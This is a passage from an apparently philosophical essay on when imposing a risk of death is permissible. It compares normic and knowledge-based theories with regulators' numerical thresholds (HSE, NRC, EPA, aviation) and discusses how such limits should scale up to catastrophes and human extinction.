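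Their second objection concerns diseases that are abnormal but cheap to treat, such as diabetes and an underactive thyroid. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A disease that would need a lot of explanation in a healthy person needs much less in someone who has its symptoms. Lyme disease may have no symptoms at first, but Smith thinks someone booking a trip who has no rash and knows of no tick bite is permitted to ignore the possibility of being infected.

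That seems right for the traveller, but less so for a health service deciding whether to test apparently healthy babies for thyroid disease. If it would be abnormal for each baby to have the disease, it would be equally abnormal for any baby in a group of a million to have it. The service could then ignore the disease even if its records showed that it affected one baby in 3,000, or about 330 of the million. Smith could say that the records make each birth like a draw in a lottery, so the disease is no longer abnormal. But he would then have to explain why accident statistics don't make driving like a lottery too.

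The third objection is that the worst risks may be the most abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson's example is radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials give off. Very high levels are more dangerous and more abnormal than ordinary ones, so the theory might let a builder ignore them. Smith answers that a high level in one batch doesn't need explaining just because the average level is known to be low. It would need explaining if the batch had passed a thorough test, and the builder might then be entitled to ignore that risk.

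He concedes that his theory lets people ignore some extremely bad outcomes, but he thinks this is correct. Suppose someone is choosing between two grocery shops, and the route to one passes some diplomatic buildings. Driving that way slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, which could wreck urgent negotiations and lead to nuclear war. If the shopper took this risk into account, it might outweigh differences in price and distance.

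The example shows that a shopper may ignore some catastrophes, but the same permission is more worrying for people whose job is to prevent them. In a well-designed nuclear reactor, a meltdown requires several safeguards to fail at once, so each working safeguard makes a meltdown more abnormal. If a meltdown became abnormal enough, the theory would let the operators ignore it in their decisions, even when deciding whether to remove a safeguard.

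### Whether a fatal crash needs explaining

Smith thinks driving to the pharmacy is like making toast. If the drive killed someone, there would have to be an explanation, such as brake failure, the driver losing consciousness or somebody running in front of the car. If Smith is right, ordinary driving imposes only a low normic risk and infringes nobody's right.

His view also handles the drunk driver better than the probability threshold does. If she hits a pedestrian, her being drunk largely explains why, and it is already part of her act. This depends on describing her act as driving drunk instead of simply as driving. Smith acknowledges that a complete theory would need a principle for deciding how much an act's description should include.

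Sober driving is a harder case. Many crashes begin with an ordinary lapse, such as a glance at a phone or a misjudged gap, and over a long enough drive such a lapse is normal. Whether a pedestrian is crossing at that moment seems to be a matter of chance, much like whether a revolver's loaded chamber comes up.

Accident statistics make this worry more serious. On NHTSA's figures, about 70 people a day died in 2024 in crashes involving a driver whose vehicle they were not in. Although some of those drivers were drunk, many were not. One could therefore argue as follows:

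1. If no sober driver in the United States killed anyone tomorrow, that would need explaining. So it is normal for some sober driver to kill someone.
2. By the rule for "or", there is a particular sober driver for whom killing someone tomorrow would be normal.
3. The evidence doesn't distinguish her from millions of other sober drivers.
4. So killing someone would be a normal outcome for each of them, and each imposes the highest possible normic risk.

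If this is right, the problem of paralysis returns. Smith's obvious reply is to reject step 1. If a harmless trip is the most normal outcome for every driver, then a day on which every trip is harmless is the most normal kind of day, however improbable. This reply is consistent, and it matches what he says about the roof. But it means that the most normal kind of day on American roads has practically no chance of happening.

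For Smith, the threshold between permitted and forbidden risks is a degree of abnormality. It must be above the abnormality of a death at roulette, which is 0, and no higher than that of a death from toast. A death from driving fast past a school presumably falls between the two. Smith gives no value for the threshold, and choosing one is hard. The ranks order outcomes, but nobody has a procedure for deciding whether worn brakes and a missed service count as one departure from normality or two.

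### Knowing that nobody will come to harm

The knowledge rule that Tenenbaum considers goes back to Isaacs's *Duty and knowledge* (2014), although Lazar says in *Duty And Doubt* that Isaacs doesn't endorse it. Applied to risk, the rule is that an agent may act, as far as risk is concerned, if she knows the act will harm nobody. If she doesn't know this, she needs a justification.

This rule also distinguishes the roulette case from the toast case. Intuitively, nobody knows before a lottery draw that a given ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. Likewise, with his 100,000 revolvers, A can be almost certain that the gun won't fire, but he doesn't know it. He does seem to know that his toaster won't kill B.

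A driver would ordinarily say that she knows she will reach the shops without killing anyone. But there is an argument that she doesn't:

1. If she knows that she will harm nobody, she can infer, and so come to know, that no child will run out too close for her to stop and be hurt.
2. She doesn't know this about the child. Her main reason for believing it is that such accidents are very rare, and a ticket holder has the same kind of reason to expect to lose.
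3. So she doesn't know that she will harm nobody.

If the argument works, she needs a justification for every trip. She could reject step 2 by saying that an accident would need a special explanation, while a winning ticket wouldn't. That is plausible, but it relies on the normic account's distinction, so the 70 deaths a day are a problem for her too. Or she could reject step 1 by denying that people always know what they can infer from what they know. She would then have to say that she knows she will hurt nobody but doesn't know whether she will hurt a child, which sounds absurd.

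In the fenced river case, the knowledge rule gives a better answer than Smith's thesis. A doesn't know that he will harm nobody if there is a 63 percent chance that he will harm somebody. But the choice of unit matters, as it did for Tenenbaum's soldier. The driver may know that today's trip will be harmless without knowing that a lifetime of driving will be.

The threshold is now how good the agent's evidence has to be for her to count as knowing. If high odds alone were enough, A would know that his gun won't fire once he had enough revolvers. If the evidence had to exclude every possible accident, nobody could know that a car journey will be harmless. The right standard may also depend on what is at stake. Hansson would say that he knows his revolver is empty after checking it, so on an ordinary standard the rule would let him aim it at a sleeping neighbour and pull the trigger. To forbid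 this, a defender of the rule has to say that when a life is at stake, looking into the chambers isn't enough to know that the revolver is empty.

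## The numerical thresholds regulators use

Nobody has put a number on how abnormal a harm must be, or how good the evidence of safety must be, before an agent may go ahead. Regulators need numbers that companies can check, so they use probabilities. They must also make some choices that the High Risk Thesis leaves open. A typical official limit covers *individual risk*, the chance that one source of danger, such as a power station, kills a given person within a year or a lifetime.

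### Britain's three regions

In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), first published in 1988, gives three figures and the reasons for them:

- **1 in 1,000 a year for workers.** This was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and demolition workers ran a higher risk.
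- **1 in 10,000 a year for the public.** HSE thought that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers. It noted that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.
- **1 in a million a year for a broadly acceptable risk.** This is roughly the risk of a fatal electric shock at home. HSE thought that people don't worry about a risk of this size if it brings some benefit and somebody is taking proper precautions.

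Like Buffon and Borel, HSE started from the risks people already put up with. It used its judgment to set the tenfold gap between its risk limits for workers and the public.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the scheme to work hazards in general. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons for it. A risk between the limits is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE links the upper limit to the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Below that limit, it relies mainly on comparing costs and benefits.

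This closely resembles the scheme with a prohibition threshold *t* and a de minimis threshold *d*, except that operators must still reduce risks below the lower line wherever reasonably practicable, though HSE wouldn't usually ask for more. HSE mainly uses the lower line to decide where to direct its attention, which seemed the most defensible use of a de minimis rule.

The continuing duty to reduce risk also gives the right answer about low-risk roulette. Suppose A has 200,000 six-chamber revolvers with one bullet among them, and plays once a year on B. B's annual chance of death is 1 in 1.2 million, which is within the range regulators treat as broadly acceptable. But A can remove the risk just by giving up the game, so the duty, if applied to him, would rule it out at any odds.

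For risks between the two limits, HSE sometimes compares the costs of reducing the risk with the benefits. In 2001, it valued each death prevented at about £1 million. Suppose 1,000 people near a factory each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by it, and a new valve would halve that chance. The valve would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, a benefit worth £5,000. The comparison supports fitting the valve if it costs less than £5,000 a year, and perhaps if it costs more, because regulators can weight the comparison towards safety.

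HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The average risk of death from domestic gas was 1 in 1.51 million a year, below HSE's lower limit, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced more danger than the average person. HSE calls its numbers guidelines, to be applied with common sense.

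HSE also uses stricter numbers where safety is cheaper. Michael Barnes, the inspector at the Hinkley Point nuclear inquiry, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the public's risk of death. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry as a whole but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could broadly meet it. HSE also advises against most new housing near chemical plants where the yearly risk of death is above 1 in 100,000, since refusing permission costs much less than making existing sites safer. These choices are sensible, but they mean the cost of avoiding a risk helps determine the limit. A limit based purely on what each person may demand would presumably not depend on whether the power station was new.

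### American goals and limits

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical goals for the risks of nuclear power. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living within a mile of a plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of that person's risk of death from all other accidents. For people living near a plant, the risk of death from cancer caused by nuclear power should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from cancer with other causes. Adler converts the goal for prompt deaths into a limit of 1 in 2 million a year.

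According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commission chose the 0.1 percent ratio because it considered it low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern. The commission added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant, so the figure is not a prohibition threshold. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee had proposed two numbers for each kind of risk, a goal and a higher limit above which a plant would be unacceptable, but the 1986 policy contains only goals.

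Because the goal is tied to other risks, nuclear plants could become twice as dangerous and still meet it if the country's roads and homes became twice as dangerous. People living near the plants would have at least as much reason to object as before.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally uses a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million for added lifetime cancer risk. For hazardous air pollutants, it treats about 1 in 10,000 as the presumptive limit for the most exposed person, and tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. For abandoned waste sites, according to Adler, it does not require a clean-up if the risk at a reasonable maximum exposure is below 1 in a million. The range lets officials consider cost, feasibility and the quality of the evidence.

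Aviation regulators set their limit for each way an aircraft can fail. The designer of a large airliner has to show that any failure that would be catastrophic has a probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators reached this figure in three steps:

1. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours.
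3. Assuming that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, each may have a hundredth of that, or 1 in a billion.

The figure of 1 in a billion comes from dividing a total risk of 1 in 10 million per hour into 100 shares, and the number of shares is an assumption.

### The same numbers in one unit

The table below converts these figures into a yearly risk and a risk over 70 years. For aviation, it assumes a passenger who flies 50 hours a year and dies if a catastrophic failure occurs.

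| Limit or goal | Yearly risk | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 23 (over 45 working years) |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 143 |
| Aviation, all 100 failures together | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,900 |
| EPA, upper end of the range | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 14,000 |
| NRC, goal for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 29,000 |
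| Aviation, one failure | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 290,000 |
| EPA, lower end of the range | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1 million |

The regulators' figures for the public differ by a factor of up to 7,000. HSE and the EPA both use 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but HSE applies them to a year and the EPA to a lifetime. Over a 70-year lifetime, this makes the EPA's figures 70 times stricter, so its higher figure is close to the level at which HSE usually stops asking for improvements. Borel also used 1 in a million, but for a single day, which makes his limit about 25,000 times looser than the EPA's 1 in a million.

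The gap exists partly because the agencies measure different risks. HSE's limits concern death, and its public limit covers everything a large industrial plant does. The EPA's range concerns cancer, which is not always fatal, and often covers a single pollutant or site. An estimate of one in a million is also usually an upper bound. According to Open University teaching material, the actual risk is likely to be much lower and could be zero. Combining a cautious estimate with a strict limit can therefore make two agencies look further apart than they are.

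### How one in a million became a standard

Toxicologists traditionally believed that each person can tolerate some dose of a poison without harm. Adler explains that for chemicals that don't cause cancer, regulators often take the highest dose with no observed bad effect on animals and divide it by a safety factor, typically 100. This doesn't work for carcinogens if every dose carries some risk. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* presents de minimis limits as policy thresholds that can replace the scientific thresholds regulators no longer believe in.

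In a 1961 paper on interpreting animal tests, Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute proposed treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as virtually safe. In 1973, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed using that figure for traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in food. Its final 1977 rule raised the permitted lifetime risk to 1 in a million, because the agency thought the stricter figure would restrict useful drugs and do little to benefit health.

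Other agencies later used one in a million for quite different purposes, including cleaning up waste sites. Kathryn Kelly traced the figure's history in a 1991 paper and found it had little scientific basis. It originally meant "essentially zero", but people came to treat it as the definition of an acceptable risk.

The change of purpose matters because the number of people exposed also changed. If all 230 million Americans of the early 1980s had eaten a food with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, about 230 of them would have developed cancer as a result. At the same risk, the expected number of cancers among 1,000 neighbours of a waste site is 0.001. An agency could therefore have good reason to allow a higher individual risk at the waste site, although the neighbours might disagree.

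### Two American court cases

In 1980, the US Supreme Court struck down a new limit on workplace exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted concentration from 10 parts per million to 1, on the view that no exposure was known to be safe. The leading opinion required a threshold, holding that OSHA first had to show that workers faced a significant risk.

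The opinion gave two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk would clearly not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The opinion left OSHA to decide where between these two probabilities a risk becomes significant.

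These examples differ by a factor of a million mostly because one is about a single drink and the other is about repeated exposure. Someone who has eight drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 204,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about 1 in 4,900, or about a fifth of the risk from the vapour.

Adler reports that OSHA won't regulate a workplace carcinogen if the risk over a working life is substantially below 1 in 1,000. Over 45 years, this is about 1 in 45,000 a year, compared with HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers. HSE's figure limits the risk employers may impose, whereas OSHA's determines when the government may interfere, so the benzene ruling doesn't show that an employer wrongs nobody by imposing a risk below OSHA's threshold.

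In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a US federal appeals court rejected a threshold below which cancer risks from colour additives would be permitted. The Delaney Clause bans colour additives that cause cancer in people or animals, but the FDA had approved two dyes because it considered their risks trivial. It estimated the lifetime risk from one of them, Orange No. 17, at 1 in 19 billion. At that rate, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.013 even if all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used the dye. The court accepted that the risk was tiny, but ruled that Congress had made no exception for such risks.

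The Delaney Clause resembles a narrow version of the Risk Thesis, but its zero threshold doesn't lead to paralysis, because people can do without a particular orange dye. They would have to give up much more if the same rule applied to driving or electricity. This suggests that whether a zero threshold is workable depends largely on how easily people can do without the activity. The dye is also a difficult case for the view that low probability alone makes a risk permissible, because even a tiny risk is hard to justify if hardly anybody benefits from it.

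### Asking laypeople

HSE inferred its limits largely from the risks people already lived with, but asking people is more direct. In research published in 2023, 1,350 laypeople took part in two surveys, one about risks and the other about the costs of regulation.

The risk survey was about an involuntary extra lifetime risk of premature death from a consumer product with moderate benefits. Respondents said how small the risk would have to be for them not to spend a moment thinking about it, and how large it would have to be for them to strongly object, on ethical grounds, to ever having to face it. To make the scenario personal, the researchers also showed them a doctor giving bad news to a patient whose surname the respondent had chosen.

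Respondents typically considered a risk of 1 in 770,000 too small to think about and a risk of 1 in 570 intolerable. Spread over 70 years, these are about 1 in 54 million and 1 in 40,000 a year. The respondents were about four times stricter than HSE's public limit and more than fifty times stricter than its broadly acceptable level. Their 1 in 770,000 figure was close to the EPA's one in a million.

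The question about intolerable risk comes closer to a prohibition threshold than most official limits do, because it concerns what people would object to on ethical grounds. But the answers varied widely, and some respondents had unusual reasons for their numbers. One chose 1 in 35 as intolerable because that was the chance of being called on in class without knowing the answer. People may also have answered near one in a million because they had heard the phrase so often.

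The cost survey used a separate sample. The typical respondent would ignore a cost of $25 a year and consider $775 a year intolerable. Combining the two surveys shows how ignoring small amounts can go wrong. If everyone paid $25 a year for 70 years to remove a 1 in 770,000 risk, the typical person would ignore both the payment and the benefit, but the country would spend about $1.3 billion for each death prevented.

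The researchers also reject Lundgren and Stefánsson's example of a world with 10²⁰ people because the real population is about 8 billion. That is a fair reply to the example, but the objection also works with the real population. If all 8 billion people faced a 1 in 770,000 risk of death, about 10,000 of them would die.

### What the numbers depend on

A numerical limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk. HSE had records of deaths in mining and from gas, but there were few serious reactor accidents to count. According to the NRC, there was no method for estimating the risks of American reactors quantitatively until 1975. Even later estimates left a good deal out. In 1988, HSE calculated that the chance of a plant failure causing an uncontrolled release was about 1 in a million per year. After allowing for dangers it couldn't quantify, it concluded that the true figure was between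 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

Regulators didn't put even a rough number on some dangers. HSE thought analysts could judge which of two plants was better protected against operators misunderstanding what was happening, but couldn't predict exactly how often such mistakes would occur. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 draft goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. A plant might therefore meet a numerical goal even though the calculation omitted the largest part of its danger.

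The limits also rely on a regulator that can inspect plants and require improvements. In Britain, much of the protection comes from the duty to reduce risk below the limit where practicable. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the NRC's proposed rule would drop a similar duty, the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Protection would then depend more on the numerical dose limits, and people exposed to less than the limit could no longer use the duty to demand an easy reduction.

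HSE's public limit is meant for people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". Electricity, for example, kills some people every year but saves many more, and nearly everyone uses it, which makes the risk easier to justify to those who bear it. HSE points out that a dam, by contrast, endangers the people living nearby, while people further away share the benefits. An individual limit caps the risk to those living near the dam at the same level whether or not they get any of its water.

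A limit on individual risk does not limit the total number of deaths. If 230 million people each faced HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, about 23,000 would die each year.

In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee said that the commission's cancer goal, which the commission had described as a limit on the risk to the population, was really an individual goal, because it didn't depend on how many people were affected. HSE puts the background risk of fatal cancer in Britain at 1 in 300 a year, and 0.1 percent of that is 1 in 300,000. That limit would allow one death a century among 3,000 neighbours and one death a year among 300,000.

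HSE has a separate limit for single accidents that could kill many people. That limit would not apply to McCarthy's river if the chemical killed people one at a time, in different places and over many years.

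## Whether the threshold should fall as the possible harm grows

HSE's limit for large accidents concerns *societal risk*, the chance that a single event kills at least a given number of people. HSE proposes to treat the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people would happen there more often than once in 5,000 years. This limit doesn't settle what to permit when an accident could kill 500 people, or 5 million. The High Risk Thesis doesn't settle it either, because its threshold *t* applies to the risk to one person, however many others might die.

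Most of the possible answers fit one formula, where *N* is the number of people an event would kill and *C* is a constant:

permitted probability = C / N^a

The exponent *a* determines how fast the threshold falls. If *a* is 0, the threshold is the same for every *N*. If *a* is 1, an event that would kill ten times as many people has to be ten times less likely, so the permitted number of expected deaths stays the same. If *a* is 2, the event has to be a hundred times less likely. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, calls a limit with *a* = 1 "risk neutral" and one with *a* = 2 "risk averse".

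HSE gives only one point and refers readers elsewhere for ways of extending it. The table extends it with each exponent.

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit, a = 0 | Yearly limit, a = 1 | Yearly limit, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

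### F–N curves

Regulators compare a site with such a limit by drawing an *F–N curve*, which plots the total yearly frequency, *F*, of all accidents that would kill *N* or more people against *N*. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 5 people, a 1 in 20,000 chance of one that would kill 60, and a 1 in a million chance of one that would kill 300. For 50 or more deaths, *F* is the sum of the last two chances, about 1 in 19,600 a year, so the plant easily meets HSE's criterion. On logarithmic scales, the limit C / N^a is a straight line that gets steeper as *a* rises, and a site meets the limit if its whole curve stays below the line.

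A limit on individual risk isn't enough by itself. In *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues point out that one accident could kill many people even if each of them faces little risk. For example, a leak might send poisonous gas over one of 20 villages, depending on the wind, and kill everyone there. If each village is equally likely to be hit, each villager's risk of death is only a twentieth of the chance of a leak.

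The Dutch limit for an industrial installation is 10⁻³/N² a year, so *a* is 2. For 50 deaths, the limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's figure, and the plant above would exceed it more than a hundredfold. However, Dutch authorities may approve a site that exceeds their limit if they give reasons, while HSE's figure is the limit of what HSE considers tolerable.

Both limits started with particular sites. HSE based its limit on Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a group of industrial installations just tolerable after improvements. Dutch officials developed theirs for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major hazard sites. Jonkman and colleagues note that similar limits now apply to very different sites, although reducing the risk costs much more at some than at others.

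The exponent of 2 can look like a guess about how much people dislike large accidents, but TU Delft shows one way to derive it. A Dutch advisory committee proposed a national limit on the expected number of deaths a year plus *k* standard deviations, a measure of how much the number could vary:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

Here β is higher for risks that people run voluntarily or benefit from. The derivation then goes roughly as follows:

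1. If an accident has a small probability *p* and would kill *N* people, the standard deviation is about N√p, which is much larger than the expected number of deaths, Np.
2. For *M* independent sites, the standard deviation is about N√(Mp).
3. Ignoring the expected deaths, which are small by comparison, the limit becomes kN√(Mp) ≤ 100β.
4. Solving for *p* gives p ≤ (100β / k√M)² / N².

With *k* = 3, β = 0.03 and 1,000 sites, this is exactly the Dutch limit of 10⁻³/N². The square appears because *p* is under a square root in the standard deviation. But the derivation gives no moral reason for using three standard deviations, and the value of β seems chosen to fit. TU Delft elsewhere uses β = 0.01 for factories, which would make the limit nine times stricter. The limit also depends on the number of sites, *M*, so a site could become unacceptable because more sites are built in another province.

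### From fifty deaths to eight billion

Extended to an event that kills all 8 billion people, HSE's criterion gives a maximum probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year with *a* = 1 and 8 × 10⁻²¹ with *a* = 2. The looser limit corresponds to one such event every 800 billion years on average, nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

These figures deserve little trust as official standards. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so it is hardly a reliable standard for human extinction. The choice of exponent also matters far more when the limit is extrapolated this far. Changing *a* from 1 to 2 makes the limit 100 times stricter when extrapolating from 50 deaths to 5,000, but 160 million times stricter when extrapolating from 50 to 8 billion. Even changing *a* from 1 to 1.1 would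 make the limit for 8 billion deaths nearly seven times stricter, and nobody has measured public attitudes to accidents that precisely.

Such a limit can be badly suited to another kind of risk, such as flooding in the Netherlands. Jonkman and colleagues calculated the value of *C* at which each low-lying area would meet a limit with *a* = 2. For IJsselmonde, near Rotterdam, it was 150, or 150,000 times the value for industrial sites. People still live in IJsselmonde, and the Dutch government responded to the country's flood risks by revising its safety standards.

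The limit on extinction risk implied by ordinary policy also depends on which policy we extend. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, began with British rules for nuclear waste, which in effect forbid a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. Keeping expected deaths constant, he concluded that the chance of killing everyone should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. This is over a thousand times stricter than the limit reached by extending HSE's criterion in the same way.

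### The natural extinction rate

A limit on human-made extinction risk can also be compared with the natural risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humans have survived to estimate how high the natural risk could be. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Using the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

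A long record of survival may be less informative than it looks, because nobody could be here to do this calculation if humanity had died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In their simplest model, the bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two, because observers who survived a high extinction rate would usually have appeared early and so would see only a short record. The bias could be severe if intelligent observers always took nearly 200,000 years to appear, but the researchers find that implausible.

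All these figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. Kent puts the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. Even 10⁻⁹ is 800 times HSE's criterion extended with *a* = 1, so under that standard a company would not be allowed to run even a hundredth of the asteroid risk.

Some physicists and officials have concluded that an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. Kent calls this the "asteroid test" and rejects it, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that far more people die naturally. He adds that people may be able to deflect asteroids, so they don't simply have to accept the natural risk.

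The upper limits from fossils would make an even worse standard, because they depend partly on how little we know. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start from a Moroccan fossil about 315,000 years old instead of from the 200,000-year record, their most cautious limit falls from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 23,000. A regulator who tied permitted risk to that limit would have to reduce the permitted risk by more than a third because an older fossil had been found.

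### Reasons for a falling threshold

The most obvious reason to be stricter about larger disasters is that they kill more people. Kent defends this with the case of a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had calculated that its ten-year run had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of destroying the Earth by creating a hypothetical form of matter, and they presented this as a safe limit. Kent's argument is, in outline:

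1. Nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public.
2. Killing 6 billion people, the world's population at the time, is at least 6 billion times as bad as killing one.
3. A chance of a disaster is at least as bad as the certainty of its average number of deaths.
4. So a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120.
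5. So the calculated limit was not enough to justify running the collider.

The calculation gave only an upper limit on the collider's risk, and Kent says the true risk is exactly zero if current physics is correct.

Step 3 is the most controversial. Hansson points out that minimizing expected deaths reliably saves lives when there are many similar accidents, as on the roads, because actual deaths then come close to the expected number. That can't happen with a nuclear war or another event that might end everything. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number very seriously but won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone, because of the disputes about tiny probabilities of vast outcomes. This caution seems right. But Hansson's point removes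 only one reason for thinking that a chance of killing 8 billion people is exactly 160 million times worse than the same chance of killing 50, and doesn't show that it is no worse.

If only expected deaths matter, *a* should be 1. A higher exponent needs a further reason to give deaths more weight when they happen together. TU Delft notes that people may value the loss of 1,000 lives in one explosion differently from 1,000 separate deaths in traffic. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes official guidance that judgments about whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". One possible reason is the effect on survivors. After a fire kills one resident, a town still has its schools, its hospital and the victim's friends, but it may not recover from losing half its residents.

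Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody is left to recover. Nobody can be compensated either, so someone who risked extinction would never pay anything under McCarthy's proposal, which requires payment only if the harm occurs. No regulators would survive to learn from the mistake, whereas Jonkman and colleagues describe Dutch and European rules on industrial hazards as a response to severe accidents.

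However, these reasons don't support a threshold that falls smoothly as the possible harm grows. *Extinction of the human species* notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. An event that killed 99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 80 million, who might recover and learn from what happened. If irreversibility is what matters, the threshold should drop sharply somewhere between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone, but C / N^a has no such drop.

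The same is true of future generations. Kent assumes that Earth could support about 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, each living about a century. Extinction would then prevent about 10¹⁷ lives, and counting them would lower his limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. He cites the British rules for nuclear waste, which protect future people at least as well as people now. But those rules protect people who will exist whatever happens to the waste, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing. It is hard to say whose right that would infringe, and Kent concedes a similar difficulty. The loss of those lives may still be a very strong reason against risking extinction, even if no one would have a complaint about it.

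### What each person can object to

Suppose A's act gives B a one in a million chance of death. In one case the harm would kill only B, and in another it would kill everyone. B loses his own life either way, so if his claim is only against being killed, it is no stronger in the second case. Everyone else has a claim in that case too, but each claim is only as strong as B's. These claims justify a stricter threshold only if we also assume that the claims of different people add up.

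Hansson objects that adding up harms ignores the fact that they happen to different people. In his example, a factory can stop a gas leak by sending in a repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying. It can instead release the gas, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the factory sends the repairman and 10 if it releases the gas, but Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker may refuse to send the repairman to his probable death.

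This seems a reasonable judgment about the repairman, but it doesn't apply to extinction. The objection to sending him in is that he would bear a far greater risk than anyone else, whereas everyone bears the same risk when all would die together.

Opponents of scaling still have to explain why it is worse to risk killing everyone than to risk killing only B. They can reply, as in the river case, that A has a reason to avoid deaths apart from anyone's rights, and add that this reason grows with the number of people. Such a reason fits the middle region between *d* and *t* better than it fits a right. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise think that limits on likelihood and severity may draw mostly on a principle of utility. But HSE bases its upper limits mainly on fairness to individuals and makes its societal criterion an upper limit too,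 so its practice doesn't separate fairness from utility.

### Crossing the street

A threshold that falls fast enough brings back the problem of paralysis. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a global catastrophe, which he thinks is greater than 10⁻³⁰. His example is Sarajevo in 1914, where wrong turns and chance meetings led to the First World War. If the permitted probability of a catastrophe is lower than the chance that a pedestrian starts one, nobody may cross the street.

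Whether this happens depends on *a* and *N*. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in a billion chance each year that someone crossing a street sets off events that kill everyone. If that risk is divided equally among 8 billion people, each person's share is about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁸. With *a* = 1, HSE's extended criterion easily permits that. With *a* = 2, the limit is 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁰, so each person who crosses streets for a year exceeds it about sixteenfold.

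Counting future people makes the problem worse. Häggström mentions an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. With that number and *a* = 2, the limit would be about 5 × 10⁻³³ a year, below even the 10⁻³⁰ that Häggström takes as a minimum for crossing a street once.

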